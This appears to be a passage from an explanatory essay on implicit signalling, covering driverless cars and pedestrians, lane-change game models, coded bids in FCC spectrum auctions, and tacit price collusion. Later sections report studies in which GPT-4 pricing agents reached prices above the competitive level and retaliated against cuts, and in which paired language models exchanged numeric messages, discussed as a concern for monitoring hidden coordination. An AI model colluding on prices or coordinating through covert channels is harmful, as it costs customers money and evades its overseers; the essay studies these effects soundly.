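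In a similar study by Berge and colleagues (2025), only 30% of cyclists noticed unprompted that there was no driver, although 98% did when the experimenters prompted them. Mohammad and colleagues told people in a simulator that a car was either automated or driven by a person, but made it move the same way in both cases. Drivers treated the two alike when overtaking. Studies that drew attention to the automation beforehand more often found a difference.

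So these experiments give little evidence that people exploit cars that drive as people do. But the experiments are a weak test of Millard-Ball's argument, which is about people who have learned that a car will always give way. If most people still don't notice that a car is driverless, they have had little chance to learn this.

The same inattention protects driverless cars from pedestrians stepping out in front of them. If driverless cars always yielded but looked like any others, and 90% of human drivers yielded, stepping out would become worthwhile only once driverless cars made up about 90% of the traffic. Until then, too many human drivers might not stop. A roof light that identifies driverless cars removes this protection.

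### Risk, penalties and manners

*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) models a car and a pedestrian, or two cars, approaching the same point. At each turn, both choose to go slow or fast. If position is their only signal, the best strategy for each includes a small chance of letting a collision happen.

A version with a single decision explains this result. Each side gains 1 by going while the other waits, gets 0 by waiting and loses 100 if both go. In two equilibria, one side always goes first, and a traffic rule can determine which side. If nothing distinguishes the two sides, each goes with probability 1/101, which makes both indifferent between going and waiting. They collide once in 10,201 encounters. Both wait in about 98% of encounters, so this is also an inefficient way to share a road.

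A driverless car could deter pedestrians by refusing to yield slightly more than one time in 101. But the threat isn't credible if the car decides on the spot, because once somebody is in the road, braking delays the car by a few seconds, while failing to brake could kill that person. The manufacturer would have to program the refusal in advance and tell people about it.

Such a policy would hurt people who weren't exploiting anything. If a pedestrian, perhaps a child or someone looking at a phone, stepped out by mistake in one encounter out of 1,000, a fleet with a million encounters a day would hit about ten people daily, even if the policy deterred everyone else. The car would also have to refuse more often if pedestrians could jump back. If only one refusal in ten ended in a collision, it would have to refuse 9% of the time to deter people.

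A pedestrian will wait even for a car that is certain to stop if the expected fine for stepping out is worth more than the 1 gained by doing so. A fine worth 20 would be enough if the police caught more than one offender in 20. Embarrassment or consideration for the passengers could have the same effect. Social norms already have some of this effect where pedestrians have priority by law, although norms that protect a human driver might not extend to an empty car.

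A less drastic policy, which may save the car some time, is to hide the intention to yield by braking late. This works only on pedestrians who are unsure what the car will do, since anyone who knows that it always stops can step out before it brakes. In Tian and colleagues' experiment, people were worse at recognising that the car was yielding when it braked late. The car also had to brake much harder. From 55 km/h and 3 seconds away, it decelerated at 5.72 m/s², compared with 2.69 m/s² when it braked at once. On a wet road or with another car close behind, the harder braking could cause an accident, and the pedestrian bears most of the added risk of late braking.

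### A driver who can leave the indicator off

In 2020, *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* still called models of signalling "a distant research frontier". Later work began with cars changing lanes. *Modelling Implicit and Explicit Communication Between Road Users* (Bitar, Crusat and Watling, 2024) presents a game in which a driver in the main lane can signal to a driver who wants to join. The joining driver's intention is always clear.

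In *To Signal or Not to Signal?*, Bitar and three colleagues (2026) describe a game in which the joining driver can hide it. They cite research suggesting that people cooperate less with driverless cars than with other drivers, so hiding it might help driverless cars.

1. The joining driver either indicates or starts to force a way in without warning.
2. If the joining driver indicates, an attentive main-lane driver decides whether to make room or block. If the joining driver forces a way in, the main-lane driver has no chance to block.
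3. The joining driver goes ahead or backs out.
4. The main-lane driver follows normally, tailgates as a punishment, or is too distracted to react for several seconds.

The main-lane driver is attentive with probability 0.75 and cooperative with probability 0.6. The joining driver knows these probabilities and updates them from signals such as eye contact, gestures and changes of speed. Both drivers lose payoff for discomfort, lost speed and following too closely, and lose 250 for a crash. The best possible payoff is 0.

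The researchers simulated 300,000 encounters for each row of the table. In the first three rows, the drivers know each other's preferences. In the last three, each assumes that the other is like themselves.

| Preferences | Signals | Joining car gets in ahead | Near misses | Crashes | Joining driver's payoff | Main-lane driver's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| known | none | 50.5% | 0.44% | 0% | −0.511 | −0.751 |
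| known | always | 50.4% | 0.14% | 0% | −0.492 | −0.724 |
| known | optional | 63.1% | 0.08% | 0% | −0.403 | −0.758 |
| unknown | none | 52.1% | 0.63% | 0.07% | −0.761 | −1.059 |
| unknown | always | 52.2% | 0.43% | 0.04% | −0.654 | −0.952 |
| unknown | optional | 64.9% | 0.19% | 0.01% | −0.435 | −0.809 |

The joining driver did best when signalling was optional, and still chose to signal in 38% of encounters. Drivers who started to force their way in and then backed out did about 2.6 times worse than those who indicated and waited.

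Optional signalling left the main-lane driver slightly worse off when preferences were known and better off when they were unknown. Fewer crashes probably account for about half of that gain, so the result depends on the crash penalty of 250, which the researchers didn't vary.

Surprisingly, hiding an intention made the road safer, but the game doesn't show that secrecy was the reason. A driver who forces a way in hides the intention but also moves first, and the rules then prevent the other driver from blocking. When signalling was compulsory and preferences were unknown, 115 crashes happened because one driver blocked while the other joined anyway, which can't happen after a forced join. Separating the effects would require one version in which the joining driver moves first but still indicates, and another in which the main-lane driver can block a car that hasn't indicated.

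Bitar and his co-authors also distinguish between withholding a signal and sending a false one, and warn that deliberate deception by driverless cars would conflict with what regulators and the public expect. Their result shouldn't be applied to crossings either, because a driver who is too distracted to react may kill a pedestrian who moves first by stepping out without warning.

### Drivers who prefer not to be clear

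Bitar's drivers follow payoffs that the researchers chose. *Pride and Prejudice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses recordings of traffic on American motorways to estimate how much real drivers value communication. It covers 24 mandatory and 16 optional lane changes.

Their model scores each movement a driver could make over the next three seconds. The score includes the driver's own interests, the effect on others, and two amounts of information. The first, called pride, is how much the movement changes the other driver's belief about how badly this driver wants to change lanes. They measure it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as Strouse and colleagues did for Alice's goal. The second, called inquiry, is how much this driver can expect to learn from the other driver's reaction, measured as the mutual information between that reaction and how closely the other driver is willing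 to follow.

One driver in the recordings was travelling at 22 metres per second and slowed slightly before changing lanes. A model without communication predicted that this driver would stay in lane and speed up. The new model predicted the slowing, because drivers with different tolerances would respond to it differently. For example, one who didn't mind following closely would probably speed up to close the gap. The slowing therefore tested the other driver's tolerance as well as signalling the first driver's intention.

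For each lane change, the researchers found the weights on these terms that best explained what the driver did. The weight on pride averaged −0.14 for required lane changes and −0.18 for optional ones. Only two of the 16 drivers who made optional changes had a positive weight on pride. Li and colleagues conclude that people seldom choose to express themselves clearly when they change lanes. The weight on inquiry averaged close to zero but varied more between drivers.

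Adding communication to the model reduced the average error in predicting a car's position three seconds ahead from 1.72 to 1.46 metres for required lane changes, and from 1.15 to 1.07 metres for optional ones. The researchers measured these errors on scenes they had not used to fit the model. But they had cut each lane change of about 15 seconds into 50 three-second scenes, so the test scenes probably shared footage with those used for fitting. Leaving pride out of the model raised the error to 1.59 metres for required changes and made no clear difference for optional ones.

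The model also makes two strong assumptions about the drivers. The first, taken from Bayesian persuasion, is that the sender commits to a rule for signalling, which a driver has no obvious way to do. The second is that the other driver, like the observer of the robot arm, interprets each movement as if the sender weren't trying to signal.

The researchers tested the model with ten people who drove in pairs in linked simulators. Drivers who were more expressive by the model's measure tended to say they had made their intentions clearer, except at higher levels of expression, where road rage seemed to interfere. The researchers described the evidence as significant, but it is weaker than that suggests, since the p-values for the two main correlations were 0.07 and 0.08.

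The weight on pride could be negative because drivers feared that a clear signal would prompt others to close the gap. It could also be negative because the most revealing movements, such as an abrupt swerve towards the next lane, are unpleasant or risky in ways that the model's other terms don't capture. The recordings show only how the cars moved, which isn't enough to distinguish a driver hiding an intention from one just driving smoothly.

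## Rival firms signalling through bids and prices

Two competing firms that read each other's intentions correctly may both gain at the expense of someone else, such as the seller in an auction or the customers in a shop, whereas two drivers who do so avoid a crash, usually without leaving anyone else worse off.

One well-documented case is an auction run by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American agency that manages the airwaves. Between August 1996 and January 1997, the FCC auctioned 1,479 licences for mobile phone services in a simultaneous ascending format. It had divided the country into 493 numbered markets, with three licences, D, E and F, in each.

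1. In each round, firms could bid on any of the licences they were eligible to win, in whole dollars.
2. The FCC then published every bid with the bidder's name.
3. The highest bid on each licence stood until someone beat it, usually by at least 5 to 15%.
4. All the licences stayed open until a round passed without a new bid on any of them, which took 276 rounds.

The bidding was open so that firms, which were unsure what the licences were worth, could learn from one another's bids and change their plans. But this openness also let them see who was competing with them and what else those competitors wanted.

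### Bidding in Waterloo to win Rochester

*Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) describes a dispute between two phone companies, US West and McLeod. Both wanted the D licence for Rochester, Minnesota, market number 378. McLeod also held the highest bids for the E licences in Waterloo and Marshalltown, Iowa, where nobody had challenged it since round 24. The table shows the bids in dollars.

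| Round | Rochester | Waterloo | Marshalltown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | | McLeod 287,000 | McLeod 56,000 |
| 46 | US West 568,000 | | |
| 52 | McLeod 689,000 | | |
| 55 | US West 723,000 | | |
| 58 | McLeod 795,000 | | |
| 59 | US West 875,000 | US West 313,378 | |
| 60 | | McLeod 345,000 | |
| 62 | McLeod 963,000 | | |
| 64 | US West 1,059,000 | | US West 62,378 |
| 65 | | | McLeod 69,000 |

In round 59, US West outbid McLeod in Waterloo with a bid ending in 378, the market number for Rochester. McLeod took Waterloo back, but had to bid $58,000 more. When McLeod bid for Rochester again, US West did the same in Marshalltown, which added another $13,000. McLeod then gave up Rochester. US West had also outbid McLeod in three other Iowa markets.

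The last three digits of such a bid cost at most $999, so a firm could use them to name any market almost for free. The rest of the bid was an implicit signal, because it raised the price McLeod had to pay. The bidder was threatening to do the same elsewhere and offering to stop if McLeod stopped bidding on Rochester.

A firm could make the threat without a code. NorthCoast and NextWave were competing for Canton, Ohio, where NextWave had just bid $861,000. NorthCoast responded by bidding $1,339,011 for Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, which NextWave had held for over 100 rounds. NextWave took Harrisburg back for $1,473,000, and NorthCoast won Canton with its next bid. NorthCoast ended many of its bids in 011, so those digits were not a code. GTE had similarly ended its bids in earlier auctions with the digits that spell its name on a telephone keypad. The last digits of a bid could therefore identify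 the bidder or refer to a market.

Retaliation was riskier than adding a code, because US West would have had to buy Waterloo for $313,378 if McLeod had lost interest in it. The bid was therefore a costly signal, and a firm could use one safely only if it was confident that its rival would bid again.

### Why two bidders might prefer to divide the market

Cramton and Schwartz use a simple example to show what bidders gain by not competing. Two identical items are for sale to two bidders. Each bidder values both items equally, at an amount between 0 and 100 that only that bidder knows. The price starts at zero and rises until the bidders together want no more than two items.

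Suppose one bidder values each item at 60. If both bidders settle for one item immediately, this bidder gets it for nothing and gains 60. To win both items, the bidder would have to wait until the price reached the other's valuation. There is only a 60% chance of that happening before the price reaches 60, and the bidder would then have to pay the higher price for both items, so the expected gain is only 36. In general, a bidder with valuation $v$ gains $v$ by settling and can expect to gain $v^2/100$ by trying to win both, so settling is never worse. If both bidders settle, the seller gets nothing for either item.

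Firms can easily see how to divide two identical items, but in an auction with 1,479 different licences and 153 registered bidders, they have to find out which firms most want which licences. Signals can help them do so.

### How many firms signalled and what they paid

To measure how common this was, Cramton and Schwartz used a program to search all 23,157 bids. It looked for cases where a firm that had just lost the lead on one licence outbid the same rival on another licence in which it had shown no recent interest. They checked 559 candidates by hand and kept 37 episodes, some of which covered several licences.

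Firms used codes in 23 of these episodes, and in 12 of those they won the licence they wanted within five rounds. They retaliated without a code in 14 episodes and succeeded in seven. The success rates were almost the same, which suggests that rivals often understood the threat without the code. The comparison is rough, though, because codes were easier to find and the researchers excluded some uncoded bids for working so quickly that they might have been coincidences.

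Six firms did most of the signalling, and they won licences covering about 40% of the spectrum for sale, measured by population. The table shows what they paid per person in the areas covered. The adjusted prices allow for differences between markets, such as population and the number of early bidders.

| | D and E licences | F licences |
|---|---|---|
| Six signalling firms | $2.52 | $1.67 |
| All other firms | $4.34 | $1.65 |
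| All other firms except Sprint | $3.58 | $1.65 |
| Six signalling firms, adjusted | $3.06 | $1.23 |
| All other firms, adjusted | $4.41 | $1.47 |

After adjustment, the signalling firms paid 31% less for D and E licences and 16% less for F licences, though the difference for F licences is less certain statistically. Cramton and Schwartz give these gaps as 36% and 18% because they divide by the midpoint of the two prices.

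Firms got almost no discount on the licences they won straight after signalling. Cramton and Schwartz estimate that the government lost between $12 million and $18 million on these licences, in an auction that raised over $2 billion. Retaliation raised the prices of the licences used as punishment by about $5.5 million in total.

They argue that this calculation misses most of the harm. Firms had to retaliate only where a rival was competing hard, so prices there were already high. Where the threat alone kept rivals away, nobody retaliated and the price stayed low. For the same reason, price wars are a poor guide to how much a cartel earns while its members are cooperating.

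The argument is plausible, but if it is right, the harm is hard to measure, because a successful threat leaves no trace in the bids. The lower prices the six firms paid are indirect evidence. They may also have been better at finding cheap licences, or more willing to switch when a price rose, and either would have saved them money without any signalling.

### What the Justice Department could prove

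In November 1998 the American government sued three of the bidders, Omnipoint, 21st Century and Mercury, for agreeing with rivals not to compete. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Omnipoint Corp.; United States v. 21st Century Bidding Corp* (1998) lists reasons a firm might bid on a licence. The firm might want the licence, see a bargain, need to stay active to keep its right to bid, or want to raise a rival's costs. A bid alone therefore rarely proves that a firm was proposing a deal, so the government relied on the codes to show what the firms meant.

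The clearest exchange began when Mercury bid for Indianapolis, market number 204, where 21st Century had been leading. After each firm bid there once more, 21st Century bid $3,990,204 for Baton Rouge and $1,650,204 for Biloxi, two markets where Mercury led and 21st Century had never bid. Mercury retook the lead in both with bids of $4,389,204 and $1,815,204, and by repeating 204 it showed that it had understood. 21st Century then bid once more for Indianapolis, and neither firm bid on any of the three licences again.

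Omnipoint reduced the risk of being left with unwanted licences by withdrawing the bids it used as signals. It wanted Toledo, market number 444, and put that number at the end of its bids for two markets that its rival NextWave wanted, offering $513,444 for Lancaster and $67,444 for Salisbury. It withdrew both bids in the same round, after everyone had seen them. In the next round, Omnipoint bid slightly less for each market, while NextWave bid slightly more. NextWave kept Lancaster and Salisbury and stopped bidding for Toledo, although the government alleged that NextWave would have paid more for Toledo.

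All three firms settled without admitting or denying guilt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *3 Wireless Firms Settle Bid-Rigging Suits*. The settlements barred them from using the amount of a future bid to identify a licence. The government had considered suing for damages but decided that a trial would be too costly and uncertain. The cases therefore left open whether answering a coded bid is enough to form an illegal agreement.

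The FCC also had its own rules against collusion. It fined Mercury $650,000, or $50,000 for each improper signal, and Mercury planned to contest the fine, according to RCR Wireless News' *Mercury to Fight $650,000 Fine From FCC in Bid-Signaling Case*. The FCC imposed larger fines for ordinary conversation. RCR Wireless News' *FCC Fines U S West, Western Wireless for PCS Bidding Talk* reports that the head of US West's auction team left a voice mail about bidding for an executive at another bidder's parent company. The FCC fined each side $1.2 million for discussing strategy and not reporting the discussion promptly.

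### Rules that remove a signal and rules that raise its cost

After the auction, the FCC stopped letting firms type in their own bids and had them choose from a menu, typically of nine amounts, ranging from the minimum acceptable bid to almost double the standing bid. *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Bajari and Yeo, 2008) examined how bidding changed as the rules did.

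The menu stopped firms from putting market numbers in their bids. They could still have used the menu itself as a code, since three bids with nine options each allow 729 combinations, enough to identify 493 markets. But each step up the menu added about 10% to the bid, so such a code would have been expensive. Firms do not seem to have tried it. In two auctions with menus, in 2000 and 2006, about 99% of bids were for the minimum amount, compared with 51% in an earlier auction without a menu.

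The menu did not prevent retaliation. In the 2006 auction, T-Mobile led the bidding for Hawaii from round 55 until a smaller firm, Cavalier Wireless, outbid it. In round 117, T-Mobile retook Hawaii and also outbid Cavalier in Columbia, Missouri, where T-Mobile bid in no other round. Cavalier retook Columbia in the next round and never bid on Hawaii again.

The FCC also limited withdrawals. This made Omnipoint's method riskier, because a firm that had used up its withdrawals had to keep any licence on which its rival didn't outbid it. Everyone could still see such a threat, however.

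In 2008 the FCC hid the bidders' names until the auction was over. A firm that was outbid could no longer see which rival had done it or what else that rival wanted, so it didn't know where to retaliate. The FCC had considered hiding the names in 2006, but decided to publish them if the bidders were eligible to buy at least three times what was for sale. They were eligible to buy 3.04 times as much, so the FCC published the names.

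Bajari and Yeo compared the two auctions using increasingly strict definitions of retaliation.

| | 2006, names published | 2008, names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes, loosest definition | 317 | 275 |
| Episodes, strictest definition | 38 | 17 |
| Total bids | 16,197 | 36,418 |
| Strictest definition, per 10,000 bids | 23 | 5 |

The fall is larger than it looks from the raw counts, because there were more than twice as many bids in 2008. If firms couldn't tell whom they were bidding against in 2008, most of the 17 episodes that year were probably coincidences picked up by the search, and so were some of the earlier 38. But the two auctions also had different bidders, licences and minimum prices, and Bajari and Yeo don't treat the comparison as proof that hiding the names worked.

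Hiding bidders' names may have disadvantages. MetroPCS, a smaller phone company, argued that small firms needed to know who else was bidding to reassure their lenders about a licence's value. Cramton argued in a letter on behalf of AT&T that anonymity would make the auction less efficient. In their study of the 1996–97 auction, Cramton and Schwartz had proposed more competition as a remedy, for example by giving small firms the same discounts on D and E licences that they received on F licences.

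### A price cut as a threat and a price rise as an offer

Shops and airlines can't hide their prices from competitors without hiding them from customers. They also don't need a code, because a price can communicate both a threat and an offer. Suppose two firms each choose a high or a low price every week and earn the following profits.

| | Firm B charges the high price | Firm B charges the low price |
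|---|---|---|
| Firm A charges the high price | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 3, B earns 14 |
| Firm A charges the low price | A earns 14, B earns 3 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

In any single week, each firm does better with the low price, whatever the other does. Suppose both have been charging the high price and A cuts its own. A gains 4 that week. If B responds with two weeks of low prices, A can earn no more than 6 in each, so it loses at least 8 over those two weeks compared with leaving its price alone. If A values each week's profit at a fraction $\delta$ of the previous week's, the threat of this response deters A from cutting its price when $\delta + \delta^2 > 1$, or $\delta$ above about 0.62.

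To end the price war, one firm has to raise its price first. If B does, it earns 3 that week instead of 6. If A follows a week later, both earn 10, and B more than recovers its loss. B would have no reason to take this loss unless it hoped A would follow, so A can read the increase as an offer. Economists call this tacit collusion. The firms coordinate through prices their customers can also see, without exchanging a message, and the customers pay more.

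Like bids, price changes are ambiguous. A firm may cut its price because it has too much stock or because its costs have fallen. If a rival takes the cut for an attack and retaliates, the two may start a price war that neither wanted.

Competition law has trouble with this kind of signal because it usually requires an agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American law behind the auction cases, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". A court could order Omnipoint to keep market numbers out of its bids because the numbers had no legitimate use, but it can't sensibly order a shop not to cut prices when a competitor does, since that is also how competition is supposed to work.

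### Pricing agents that avoid price wars

Software can track competitors' prices and respond faster and more consistently than people can. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano and colleagues had simple learning programs compete on price in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. This is the same pattern of threat and offer as in the example above.

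Those programs needed a very long period of trial and error, which would be costly in a real market. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) used GPT-4, a language model that needed no such training. Each firm's agent saw the past prices and sales, wrote notes to itself for the next round and chose a price. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The agents soon settled on prices above the competitive level.

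Two versions of the instructions, neither of which looked suspicious, led to different prices. Agents charged less if their instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales volume, but they still charged more than the competitive price. The agents that charged the most also wrote more often in their notes about avoiding price wars. When a competitor changed its price, agents tended to move theirs in the same direction, which is consistent with rewarding high prices and punishing low ones.

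The notes are useful evidence because a bid or price alone does not show why anyone chose it. But the reasons a model writes down may not have determined its choice. The market was also simulated, and agents built on the same model may settle on a common price more easily than the different systems that real firms use. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these results are weak evidence of how often today's models would do the same.

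Recent legal changes deal mainly with competitors who share pricing software. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), customers sued Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same program, but a federal appeals court ruled that the hotels' separate licences with the software company did not restrain trade. A Californian law that took effect in January 2026 prohibits the use of a shared pricing algorithm as part of an anticompetitive agreement. It also makes claims easier to bring, because a complaint no longer has to rule out the possibility that the firms acted independently. Neither the ruling nor the law settles what should happen when two firms with separate agents simply respond to each other's public prices, since there may still be no agreement to find.

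### Language models that can exchange only numbers

Agents might also invent a code, as the bidders did with market numbers. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) tested whether numbers exchanged between language models show any structure and affect what the models do. They used GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, all released by the end of 2025. Two copies of the same model played one of four standard games, either once or for ten rounds.

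- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does.
- In Stag Hunt, cooperating is best only if the other player also cooperates.
- In Snowdrift, each player would rather leave the work to the other, but both do worst if nobody does it.
- In Harmony, cooperating is always best.

Before choosing, each agent sent the other a list of ten numbers of up to three digits. The researchers told the agents that the list was a message, but gave the numbers no meaning. In other versions, the agents exchanged messages in ordinary language, exchanged nothing, had to produce random numbers, or saw numbers from a random number generator.

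In games played once, the five most common numbers made up 65% to 100% of all the numbers a model sent, and they often came from the game's payoffs. In Snowdrift, each player earns 3 if both cooperate, and a player who leaves the work to the other earns 5. In the most frequent exchange between two GPT-4o agents, the one with a cooperative personality sent ten 3s and the one with a selfish personality sent ten 5s.

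The numbers the agents exchanged did not reliably predict what an agent would do, though they look like a code. In Stag Hunt, the most common exchange was ten 4s from the cooperative agent and ten 3s from the selfish one. In the 18 games that began this way, the cooperative agent cooperated in nine and defected in nine.

To test whether messages influenced the receiver, the researchers looked for a statistical link between the most frequent number in a message and the receiver's choice. For games played once, the table shows how many combinations of model, game, personalities and number format had a significant link.

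| Source of the numbers | Combinations with a link |
|---|---|
| Agents told to send a message | 21 of 60 |
| Agents told to produce random numbers | 23 of 57 |
| Random number generator | 0 of 53 |

Agents therefore seem to react to numbers another agent has produced, but they did so just as often when nobody had asked that agent to communicate. The second agent also saw the first agent's numbers before writing its own, so part of the link may exist because its numbers reflected what the first agent was already inclined to do.

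The numbers also did not consistently help the agents cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they lowered cooperation between a cooperative and a selfish GPT-4o agent from 49% to 34%. Two selfish Claude Haiku agents cooperated 53% of the time after exchanging numbers and 2% after exchanging ordinary language. Selfish DeepSeek-V3 pairs also cooperated less after using ordinary language than in the other versions. Buscemi and colleagues conclude that anyone monitoring agents for hidden coordination should look for patterns in the messages, because the effects on behaviour differ too much between models.

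In an earlier version of their study, Buscemi and colleagues called these exchanges "covert communication". In the later version, they call them "instructed signalling", which is more accurate because the agents had been told to send messages and did not invent a secret channel.

Sending numbers through a channel also differs from signalling by moves, because the numbers had no effect on anyone's payoff. They were cheap talk rather than implicit signals, and resembled the last three digits of US West's bid more than the bid itself. A pricing agent can respond to a competitor's price cut without such a channel, so closing the channel would not prevent tacit collusion.

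### High prices without any signal

High prices are also weaker evidence of signalling than they may seem. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Collusion* that pricing programs can reach them while ignoring their competitors. Suppose the two firms in the pricing example use programs that record only their own prices and profits. If both happen to try the high price in the same weeks and the low price in the same weeks, each records a profit of 10 with the high price and 6 with the low one. Each program then rates the high price as better because it has never tried undercutting the other, not because it has received a threat or inferred anything about its competitor.

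Researchers can test whether high prices come from collusion or from poor experimentation by forcing one firm to cut its price, as Calvano and colleagues did. If the other firm follows and both later return to the high price, the threat of retaliation is probably real. If the other firm doesn't react, the high prices have another cause, and the first firm will learn that undercutting is profitable. Researchers can also hide each firm's prices from the other. Prices that depend on threats should then fall, while those caused by poor experimentation may stay high.

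The example of the two items for sale also shows that the right remedy depends on the cause. In the open auction, both bidders settle for one item as soon as they see that the other is still interested in two. If they instead submit sealed bids and pay the third-highest bid, neither learns anything about the other before the auction ends. Cramton and Schwartz point out that honest bidding is then an equilibrium, but it is also an equilibrium for each to bid its true value for one item and zero for the second. In that case the third-highest bid is zero, so the seller again receives nothing, even though the bidders had no way to signal.
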